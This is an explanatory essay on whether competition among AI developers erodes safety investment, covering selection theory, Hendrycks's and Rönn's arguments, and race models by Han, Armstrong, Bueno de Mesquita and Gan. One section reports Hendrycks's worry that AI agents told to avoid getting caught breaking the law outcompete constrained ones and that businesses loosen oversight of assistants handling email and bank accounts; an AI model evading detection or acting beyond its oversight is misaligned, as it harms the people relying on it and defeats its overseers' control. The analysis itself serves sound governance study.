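# Whether competition among AI developers erodes investment in safety

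## How competition can select among AI developers

AI developers compete for customers, capital and skilled staff, and each decides how much to spend on keeping its systems from causing harm. People who work on AI governance have long worried that competition reduces this spending. A company that tests for longer would release later, fall behind a less careful rival, and eventually either give up the extra testing or leave the market. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies whose models are at or near the highest current capability. Governments face a similar choice when they weigh the progress of a national AI industry against precautions that would slow it.

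In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, a start-up of about fifty people, finished training a chatbot called Claude. Perrigo's TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, held the system back for more safety testing. OpenAI, a larger rival, launched ChatGPT later that year. Claude reached the public only in March 2023, as NDTV reports, and Amodei now says the company feared that an early release would set off an arms race. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". Amodei is not a neutral source, since the story flatters his company. But even by his account, Anthropic stayed in business. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* later described a start-up worth $183 billion whose attention to safety was helping it win large business customers.

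Safety investment is any money, staff or computing power that a developer uses, or any delay it accepts, to make its AI less likely to cause harm. The months of delay in that story therefore count, just as salaries do.

### What selection requires

A practice spreads by selection when those who follow it survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for selection in 1970. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) restates them in terms that don't require genes: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

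AI developers vary in their published plans for managing risk. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that these frameworks differ substantially in scope, in the thresholds that trigger action and in how far anyone could enforce them. However, a published framework doesn't establish how much a company spends on safety, which is harder to see from outside.

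Some developers also clearly succeed more than others, but this matters here only if their success depends on their safety practices. If some grow faster for reasons unrelated to testing, competition is not selecting for or against testing.

Developers' practices stay similar over time because companies mostly keep their habits from one year to the next, rivals copy one another, and staff carry habits to new employers. For example, Amodei told Fortune (2023) that Anthropic's founders started the company with a shared belief that larger models needed alignment or safety work in addition to scale. This similarity meets Hendrycks's definition of inheritance, which requires only that one version resemble the next. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) adds that variation must not be too fast. If developers rewrite their safety practices every few months, before the market has had time to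 reward or punish the old ones, selection can have very little effect.

### How a careful developer can lose

Competition selects among AI developers most directly when one goes out of business or is bought by a rival. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. A developer that earns too little from one generation of models may be unable to pay for the next. If it closes, its testing practices end too, and if a rival buys it, the buyer decides which of them to keep.

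Most firms that lose ground survive, however, and competition can select among them less severely by shifting customers, capital and staff. Bengio and colleagues note that a delay for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Investors and researchers may follow the customers. Any of these groups can move toward or away from cautious developers. Some business customers seem to prefer a careful supplier, if Fortune's account of Anthropic is right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, some of them from OpenAI's Superalignment team, over concerns that release schedules were taking precedence over safety. Such departures reduce the safety work at one company, but the industry as a whole may lose little if the same people go to a rival.

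Practices can spread through imitation even if no developer fails. Firms copy what they believe made the leader successful. Because a competitor's release dates are public but much of its internal testing is not, a follower may copy the leader's speed and miss the care behind it. Visible safety practices can spread the same way, and imitation seems to explain at least part of the run of safety frameworks published in 2025.

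Selection can also happen inside a single firm. A board may replace a manager whose caution has reduced sales with a less cautious one, who then trims the testing budget. The company keeps its name and products, so from outside it looks as if the same people changed their minds.

### Selection and foresight

A developer can also cut back on safety because it expects to lose to competitors, even if no developer has lost yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this mechanism, noting that expectations about competitors may encourage earlier deployment and less evaluation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) isolates it in a mathematical model of two profit-maximising firms. Neither firm can drive the other out of business, and only a disaster, which ends both firms' profits, can stop them. They still race under some conditions, simply because each firm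 reasons about what the other will do.

A small invented example separates the two mechanisms. Two developers, Careful and Hasty, each have a budget of $100 million. Careful spends 20 percent of it on safety and Hasty 5 percent, so the industry average is 12.5 percent. Over the next year Careful's budget grows by a tenth and Hasty's by half, and neither changes its policy. The average share falls to 11.3 percent. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change on which Hendrycks also relies, splits any such movement into two parts:

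*change in average share = (covariance of growth and safety share ÷ average growth) + (average change within firms, weighted by their growth)*

With growth factors of 1.1 and 1.5, the covariance is −1.5 and average growth is 1.3, so the first part accounts for the whole drop of about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose instead that the two firms grow equally, but Careful cuts its own share from 20 to 17.7 percent out of fear. The average again falls to about 11.3 percent, but entirely through the second part. Imitation also appears in the second part, which makes it hard to identify the causes from industry figures. Only the order of events distinguishes imitation from fear, because a firm imitates a rival after the rival has succeeded and acts out of fear before then.

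Credible evidence that a rival is holding back can ease a developer's fear of that rival, but differential growth changes only when the payoffs change, whatever developers believe. Developers can also anticipate a catastrophe that has never happened, but it has no effect on selection because no developer has yet lost customers over it.

### The economic theory behind the idea

Economists described selection among firms long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the future is too uncertain for firms to maximise profits deliberately. Instead, competition eliminates firms that make losses and leaves those that make profits, whatever their intentions. He compared imitation, innovation and profit to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on randomly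 chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might wrongly credit them with foresight.

Two of Alchian's points bear directly on safety. The first is that a firm survives by being better than its actual competitors, not by reaching some ideal standard. Testing is therefore a handicap only to the extent that rivals do less of it. The second is that long survival proves nothing about skill until one knows how many competitors started. Alchian illustrates this with a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

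Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned the idea into working models, most fully in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson 1995) explains how these models work. Each firm has routines, which are settled ways of producing, investing and searching for improvements, and these play the role of genes. In every period, firms produce according to their routines, and the market sets prices, which determine profits. Profitable firms expand and unprofitable ones contract. Firms also search for better techniques and copy profitable innovations after a lag. A rule such as "no release before outside testing" would be a routine, and it would become more common if the firms that follow it grew and less common if they did not. Nelson notes that firms differ from animals because they have no natural lifespan, their size matters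 as well as their number, and they can change their routines, whereas an animal cannot change its genes.

Frontier AI is a weak case of this process because the theory works best with many firms over many rounds, and the industry has only a handful of serious competitors and a few years of history. If chance alone eliminated two of four developers, two careful and two careless, both survivors would be careless one time in six, and the result could be mistaken for selection against safety. Investors can also carry a developer through years of losses, and a laboratory inside a large technology company need not cover its costs from its own revenue, so Alchian's test of profit applies late or not at all. States are an even weaker case because they rarely cease to exist. At this scale, competition could still plausibly work through imitation, the replacement of managers and, above all, foresight,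 which requires only two rivals and no history.

### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks's own argument is mostly about competition among AI agents, programs that pursue goals with some independence. He worries that users will adopt and copy the agents with the weakest ethical constraints. An agent instructed to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will tend to perform better and spread further. Selection has far more to act on among agents than among companies, because agents are easy to copy and their generations can be very short.

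AI systems can become harder to understand even if their developers spend more on safety every year. Hendrycks supports the claim that competition has already eroded safety with the history of the technology. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while modern language models learn by themselves and pick up abilities their makers did not foresee. This is decent evidence that successful systems have become more opaque, but weak evidence about safety investment, since a program that could only play chess hardly needed any.

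### Three meanings of "erode"

People who say that competition erodes safety investment may mean that developers spend less on safety in total, that they spend a smaller share of their budgets on it, or that they spend less than the danger requires. In the Careful and Hasty example, total safety spending rises from $25 million to $29.5 million, while safety's share of all spending falls. Whether $29.5 million is enough depends on what the two firms are building.

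Policy writers are usually concerned with the shortfall. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that development may outpace safeguards and safety investment, and quotes the concern in OpenAI's charter about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition and concern for their own survival together lead firms to take less than the efficient level of care against rare, extreme losses. Such a shortfall can grow while safety budgets rise, so rising budgets do not rule it out.

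A shortfall in safety spending does not prove that competition is to blame, because a monopolist would also spend too little if most of the harm fell on other people. Isolating the effect of competition requires comparing competing developers with the same developers under a limit that binds them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this comparison in a model of how much computing power laboratories put into research. In the model, removing the contest between laboratories closes over ninety percent of the gap in the probability of catastrophe between racing and coordinated laboratories. The figure depends on the model's calibration, which assumes that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research.

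### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the literature starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two developers, A and B, share a market worth 10. If they behave alike, each gets 5. If only one cuts its testing, it releases first and takes 8, and the other gets 2. Each developer that cuts testing also creates a shared hazard, with an expected loss of 2 for A and 2 for B. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

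| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A cuts testing** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B tests, developer A gets a payoff of 6 by cutting testing and 5 by testing. If B cuts testing, A gets 1 by cutting it too and 0 by testing. A does better by cutting testing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut testing and get 1 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had tested.

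The result depends on the expected loss from each careless developer, *h*. A developer does better by cutting than by testing only while *h* is below 3, the market share it gains by going first. Above 3, self-interest alone makes both developers test. The literature on AI races treats the range between 0 and 3 as the dilemma zone, where everyone would be better off if all were safe, yet unsafe conduct spreads. Much of the disagreement about AI competition is about whether the industry is in that range. The table also leaves out customers who punish careless products, and it describes a single encounter, whereas real developers meet again with every release and can respond to one another's conduct.

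Both foresight and selection can drive the game. Two executives who calculated their payoffs would end up in the bottom right corner. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) describes its subject as the study of competing strategies whose success depends on how common the others are. In this setting, the strategy with the higher payoff spreads through the population even if nobody calculates.

Different answers to these questions lead to four views of AI competition. The first is that careless developers win, because skipping precautions makes them faster and their success spreads the habit, as in the race model that Han summarises. The second is that rivals race knowingly and can sometimes restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, and that it gives way to restraint when the risk is high. The third, more hopeful view is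 that competition rewards safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that rivalry among the firms that build products on a language model generally raises their safety spending above the level that would maximise industry profit, although the model's provider may still spend too little. The fourth view, which draws on work such as Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025), is that the outcome depends on competition between groups of firms or states, since a group whose members cooperate may outdo one whose members undercut each other.

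## The case that careless developers win

Hendrycks bases his pessimistic argument on the fact that a careful AI developer controls only its own products. He expects many developers to compete and some to take shortcuts on safety to get ahead. He thinks businesses and governments will adopt whichever systems work best, and developers that fall behind will copy those systems. So even if several developers build safe AI, less scrupulous ones can still outcompete them. He contrasts this with a scenario he considers highly improbable, in which a laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a price low enough to discourage rivals. Its trustworthy staff then determine what most advanced AI is like.

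In a TIME essay, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), Hendrycks traces part of the pressure to the businesses that use AI. In his example, a chief executive lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then buy things from the company's bank account. Businesses that restrict their AI more tightly fall behind, so the executive loosens oversight further. A developer whose product insisted on human approval would presumably lose that customer. Hendrycks also expects a business that steals trade secrets or deceives regulators to outperform principled competitors when the offence is profitable and hard to detect.

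Hendrycks concedes that developers have some economic reasons to make their models safer, but believes that the desire for performance outweighs them. He measures neither, so he identifies a pressure without showing that it is the stronger one. His own example of selection outside biology, the decline of Internet Explorer, weakens his case, because the browser lost users partly through its reputation for being vulnerable to security threats. Competition removed the less safe product in that case, probably because the people at risk were also the ones choosing the browser. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats Hendrycks's argument, while *The Selfish Machine* accepts that markets weed out unsuccessful AI systems but disputes that the survivors will be selfish.

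Kristian Rönn applies similar reasoning to companies and states in general. He co-founded the carbon-accounting company Normative and earlier worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) is about what he calls Darwinian demons. In *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, a summary of the book, he defines them as selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour and cause widespread harm over time. His publisher, Penguin Random House, instead describes them as impulses rooted in human nature. The difference matters for AI because selection pressures would remain even if thoughtful executives replaced all the reckless ones.

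Rönn described that pressure in an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*. He said that boards dismiss executives who don't maximise revenue because investors press them to, and that those investors answer to investors of their own. His book opens with the mining boom town of Picher, Oklahoma. The mine's executives meant no harm, but heaps of toxic waste killed residents and eventually emptied the town.

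Rönn illustrates the trap with the Grand Banks cod fishery, where each crew gained by overfishing until the stock collapsed. He concludes that without enforced quotas or some other incentive to cooperate, defectors will eventually displace all cooperators. He expects some countries to drop AI safety rules to attract companies, much as tax havens cut taxes. He also cites a 2016 study of self-driving cars, in which most people wanted the cars to protect everyone, including pedestrians, but were much less willing to buy such a car themselves. If AI customers are similar, safety measures that mainly protect strangers will win a developer little business.

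However, cooperators vanish entirely only if defecting is more advantageous than cooperating no matter how many others cooperate. Whether that is true of AI depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting corners and how likely it is to suffer for doing so.

### A model of the race

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) turned these quantities into a mathematical model. Teams, which may be companies or countries, race to dominate some field of AI. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skips them.

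| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main examples |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | rounds a safe team needs to finish | 100 (short race) or 1,000,000 (long race) |
| *B* | prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| *b* | revenue the teams share in each round | 4 |
| *c* | cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| *s* | speed of an unsafe team, if a safe team's is 1 | 1.5 |
| *p_r* | probability that a team that never takes precautions has a setback and loses all it has earned | varies |
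| *p_fo* | probability, in each round, that an unsafe team is found out and earns nothing for that round | varies |

At these values, an unsafe team finishes a short race in about 67 rounds and a safe team in 100. Teams that finish together split the prize. A team's risk of a setback is proportional to how often it skips precautions, and only that team bears the loss.

Each team follows one of three strategies. An *always safe* team takes precautions in every round, and an *always unsafe* team never does. A *conditionally safe* team starts out safe and then does whatever its opponent did in the previous round.

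Strategies spread by copying. In a population of 100 teams that race in pairs, a team occasionally compares its own average payoff per round, *f_own*, with another team's, *f_other*. It adopts the other team's strategy with probability

*1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(f_other − f_own)))*

The number *β* measures how closely copying follows success. When *β* is zero, teams copy at random. In the main examples *β* is 0.1, so a team that earns 10 less per round than another will copy it 73 percent of the time, and the higher-earning team will copy the lower-earning one 27 percent of the time.

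*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), a follow-up that uses the same copying rule, points out that imitation can't change anything once all teams play alike. Change then has to come from a team that tries something different at random. Han and colleagues calculate how likely that team's strategy is to spread to all the others, and from this the share of time the population spends in each state over the long run.

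### Short races

In a short race the prize matters far more than revenue along the way. A prize of 10,000 spread over 100 rounds is worth 100 per round, while the teams share only 4 in revenue each round. The payoffs are therefore easiest to read in units of *B/W*, the prize per round, ignoring *b* and *c*.

Two safe teams finish together and get half a unit each. If a safe team competes against an unsafe one, the unsafe team finishes first and takes the whole prize, so the safe team gets nothing. Because the unsafe team finishes in fewer rounds, the prize is worth *s* units per round to it. It keeps the prize with probability 1 − *p_r*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *p_r*) per round. Two unsafe teams each get half that expected payoff. The table gives one team's payoff, with numbers for *s* = 1.5 and *p_r* = 0.6.

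| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe team** | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0 |
| **Unsafe team** | *s*(1 − *p_r*) = 0.6 | *s*(1 − *p_r*)/2 = 0.3 |

Each team earns 0.5 if all teams are safe and 0.3 if all are unsafe. But an unsafe team earns more than a safe one against either kind of opponent, so the teams face a prisoner's dilemma and carelessness spreads.

In general, teams do better all safe than all unsafe when 1/2 is greater than *s*(1 − *p_r*)/2, which rearranges to

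*p_r > 1 − 1/s*

At a speed of 1.5, the threshold is 0.33. To find out which strategy spreads, Han and colleagues ask which is risk-dominant, meaning which does better against an opponent equally likely to play either. If safe play is risk-dominant, a lone safe team is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone unsafe team is to take over a safe one. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition 1/2 + 0 > *s*(1 − *p_r*) + *s*(1 − *p_r*)/2, or

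*p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)*

At the same speed, this threshold is 0.78. The two thresholds divide short races into three zones. Below 0.33, in what Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and gives the teams the higher payoff. Between 0.33 and 0.78, in the dilemma zone, unsafe development spreads even though safe development would give the teams a higher payoff. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, safe development spreads and gives the higher payoff.

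In the upper part of the dilemma zone, where *p_r* exceeds 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 0.67, a lone unsafe team in a safe population earns less than its neighbours. At a risk of 0.7, it gets 0.45 and they get about 0.5, so a population of safe teams is stable against a single careless newcomer. But safe teams still earn nothing against unsafe ones, so they do better only when they make up more than about 82 percent of the population. Over the long run, chance breaks up a safe population more easily than an unsafe one, and carelessness is still the strategy that spreads. Rönn's prediction that defectors replace everyone therefore holds for any starting mix of teams in the part of the zone below 0.67, but above that the outcome depends on how many teams were safe at the start.

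Conditionally safe teams don't change this result, because they fall behind always unsafe opponents in the first round, never catch up, and get no share of the prize.

### Regulation outside the dilemma zone

The model gives a reason to regulate short races only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone a safety rule has little effect, because the teams already take precautions. In the innovation zone, at a risk of 0.1, the rule would reduce each team's earnings by about a quarter, from 0.675 to 0.5. Han reports later simulations in which always sanctioning risk-takers stifled beneficial innovation whenever the gain from speed outweighed the risk.

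"Beneficial" has a narrow meaning here, since Han and colleagues measure social welfare by the teams' average payoff. The model does not include harm to customers or bystanders. In the example above, each unsafe team earns 0.175 more than a safe one would. If its carelessness harms outsiders by more than that, the rule that lowers developers' earnings makes society better off.

A regulator would also need to know which zone a technology is in. Han acknowledges that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners are usually unavailable early in a technology's development, when a regulator would most want them.

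### Long races

When the finish is a million rounds away, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and teams compete mainly for current revenue. Two safe teams each earn 1 per round, which is their half of the revenue minus the cost of precautions. If nobody detects unsafe conduct, two unsafe teams each earn 2 before accounting for the risk of a setback. The teams are therefore better off both being safe than both being unsafe only when *p_r* exceeds 0.5. Speed doesn't affect this comparison, because two equally fast teams split the revenue evenly.

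Conditional play works well in a long race, because a conditionally safe team loses a little to an unsafe opponent in the first round and then matches it for the rest of the race. At the values in the table, conditional play is risk-dominant over always unsafe play once the risk exceeds 0.25. The threshold for always safe play is 0.64, because an always safe team keeps giving up revenue to a faster rival.

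Between 0.25 and 0.5, safety can spread even though the teams would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases, the opposite of their advice for the dilemma zone in short races. However, this part of the result depends on a questionable entry in their payoff table. A conditionally safe team that retaliates against an unsafe opponent skips precautions in nearly every round, yet the table assigns it no risk of a setback. If the table included the normal risk, the team's threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, the point at which all-safe becomes better for the teams, and the mismatch would disappear.

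Detection produces a mismatch that doesn't depend on that entry. Suppose unsafe teams have an even chance of being found out in each round. A team that always plays safe then collects all the revenue whenever its opponent is caught, and safe play becomes risk-dominant even with no risk of a setback. Yet the teams would earn more if they were all unsafe, as long as the risk of a setback is below 0.33. Han and colleagues find that weaker monitoring raises average payoffs when the risk is low, and that moderate monitoring is best when the risk is high. The calculation again leaves out customers, who presumably gain something when they learn that a product is unsafe.

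In a short race, by contrast, detection makes almost no difference, because a team that is caught loses its revenue for the round but can still win the prize. The result is the same if the penalty lasts for many rounds. This assumption that a caught team can still win seems too lenient, since a developer caught selling a dangerous system might well lose the customers or the licence it needs to finish first.

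### More teams and shared setbacks

The dilemma zone grows when more than two teams race at once. Careful teams win a short race only if every competitor is careful, since a single unsafe team takes the whole prize. With *N* teams, safe play is risk-dominant only when

*p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s)*

where *H_N* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. For two teams this gives the earlier threshold of 0.78. For five teams it gives 0.94, while the lower edge of the dilemma zone stays at 0.33. Frontier AI has a handful of serious competitors, so the five-team figure is probably the more relevant one. At that level carelessness spreads unless it ruins those who practise it almost every time.

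In long races, the dilemma zone also grows with the number of teams, but partly because safety becomes harder to afford. The teams divide a fixed revenue, *b*, while each pays the full cost of its own precautions, *c*. Safe development can therefore be the most profitable choice only if *b* is greater than *N* times *c*.

Han and colleagues also model shared setbacks, in which an unsafe team's accident costs its safe opponent a fraction of its earnings, from none to all. In a short race this changes nothing, because the safe team has already lost the prize and has little else to lose. In a long race it helps unsafe teams, because safe teams now lose earnings to other teams' accidents as well as to their own precautions. At the values used above, the risk at which conditionally safe play becomes risk-dominant rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the setback goes from fully private to fully shared.

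The paper treats this as good news, because it allows more profitable risk-taking. But even when the setback is fully shared, the opponent loses no more than it has earned, and nobody outside the race is affected. That is much milder than the catastrophes that worry Hendrycks and Rönn.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Private risk restrains teams in this model, but for AI it may be a small part of the total risk. If a careless developer's system helps someone attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. The developer's *p_r* would then be low, perhaps low enough to put the developer in the innovation zone, even though the total harm is large. Accounting for harm to outsiders therefore strengthens the pessimistic case.

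The winner-takes-all prize has the opposite effect. Even a 1 percent speed advantage wins everything, so at *s* = 1.01 the dilemma zone still runs from 0.01 to 0.67. If the slower team instead kept a third of the prize, then at *s* = 1.5 and a risk of 0.6, a safe team would earn 0.33 against an unsafe opponent, while an unsafe team would earn 0.3. Against a safe opponent, a safe team would earn 0.5 and an unsafe team 0.4. A team would therefore do better by being safe whatever its opponent did, at the same risk that produced a prisoner's dilemma when the winner took everything. Anthropic survived despite releasing Claude months later than ChatGPT, which suggests that second place in this industry can be quite valuable.

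The model also assumes that when a careless winner has a setback, the prize disappears and the careful team gets nothing. If the careful team inherited the prize, safe play would become risk-dominant at a risk of about 0.54 instead of 0.78. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the accident. A scandal that ruins one company may send its customers to a safer rival, but a disaster that turns the public against AI would hurt both companies.

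In the model, every team that skips precautions gains the same fixed speed advantage. In reality, some testing takes a developer very little time, and some shortcuts cause failures that take months to repair. The modelled teams are also identical and equally likely to meet. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) drops the assumption that all teams are equally likely to meet, which matters most for deciding whom a regulator should target.

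The main pattern holds when developers can choose from more strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a related model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its opponent. The most common strategy is always unsafe play when the maximum risk is 0.10, the new strategy when it is 0.60, and conditionally safe play when it is 0.90. The result at 0.60 is hardly more hopeful than the original one, because two teams that both start unsafe and then copy each other never become safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in such a race behave as these models predict.

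Copying is the hardest assumption to reconcile with frontier AI. The predictions describe the long-run average of a population of 100 teams that race repeatedly and can study the winners before the next race. This is reasonable for a series of AI products in different markets, but it fits poorly with a single contest for general-purpose AI, in which the losers might never race again. Han and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that such AI would probably require solving many subproblems at different times, while their model treats it as one race. In a single race, teams would have to become careless through foresight rather than by copying past winners. The journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, allows for this in its opening lines, which say that belief in a race can make it real.

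## The case that rivals race knowingly, and may also hold back

Some AI executives say openly that they would prefer a slower race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" to a question about whether he would back a pause that all his rivals joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to get.

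Economists model competition between such developers by assuming that firms act only on foresight, and that no firm fails or copies a past winner. That foresight can also lead a firm to hold back, if it expects its rivals to hold back in response.

### One race, decided once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and some maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's own level of safety.

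A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n* with *n* teams. At the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team gains by changing its choice alone, gain and cost are equal:

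*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*, up to a maximum of 1

With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. The table gives the probability of disaster for an example with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
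| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting corners would help them win. If everyone can see the ranking, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none in a close race. Extra teams reduce the danger, though, when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. And when capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

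In the example with five ignorant teams, halving enmity cuts the probability of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. An enmity of 1 seems too high for commercial rivals, since a firm that loses a race is still better off than one that perishes in a catastrophe. That level may be closer to how some governments see each other.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions slow a team down but cost no money. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe ("doom" in the model).

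If the industry's total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. A single firm gains from speed only by reaching AGI sooner. When two firms each hold half the resources, speed also helps each firm beat the other to the prize, so each has a further reason to spend on it. Safety spending therefore falls, and the probability of doom once AGI arrives rises.

The model also has a critical market size above which a firm expects to lose rather than gain from achieving AGI, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

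Suppose, as an invented example, that success is worth 10 to the firm that wins, that doom is a loss of 30 for every firm, and that doom follows AGI with a probability of 30 percent. The winner expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, while a firm that stays out as a rival wins expects −9. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to build it, each firm would rather be the winner.

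Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also reduce the risk of doom when the number of firms is below the critical size, because some of the resources go to safety, but they raise it when the number is above that size. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

Bueno de Mesquita also argues that executives who call for regulation while investing billions in the technology need not be hypocrites or altruists, since a rule that binds all firms relieves each one of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

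### How much faster is a race?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan uses illustrative numbers to compare a race with a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months and is divided among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Better models speed up capability research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

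Training stronger models and keeping existing ones in use both create danger. A slower laboratory has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of the models it already has. In the baseline case, the extra knowledge reduces danger more than the longer exposure increases it.

Three racing laboratories each put half their computing power into capability research. They get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all follow the rule that is best for them as a group, the period lasts 69 months and the probability is 5.8 percent. The probability falls to 4.1 percent if every laboratory also raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent.

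These are numbers for a scenario, not estimates of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and infers the strength of the commercial contest from the assumed 50 percent research share. The common rule is also extreme. It allows only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is enough only because the supply of computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If the rule must not delay the end of the takeoff by more than a year, the lowest probability of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent.

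Two forces make the race faster than the common rule. Each laboratory ignores the losses that its own speed may inflict on the others, and each improves its odds of winning the commercial prize by arriving early. Gan combines them in a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month of delay:

*hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the monthly discount rate (0.25 percent), *κ* the advantage from a month's head start (0.075) and *π* the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake (0.5). For three laboratories the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent, because no laboratory can gain on another.

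Gan finds that removing the contest closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk, but this result depends on removing it first. Doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If each laboratory first has to count the full hazard that its research adds, the probability drops to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65 percent of the gap. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the average is 44 percent. The contest and the losses that laboratories ignore reinforce each other, so no single percentage measures how much of the danger is due to competition for the prize.

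More laboratories make the race worse in Gan's model too. Two laboratories would put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research and face a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. With four, the share rises to 95 percent, the model's maximum, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 81 percent. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of computing power among the laboratories, but Gan gives each new laboratory its own, so the finding that more laboratories worsen the race doesn't depend on a fixed pool.

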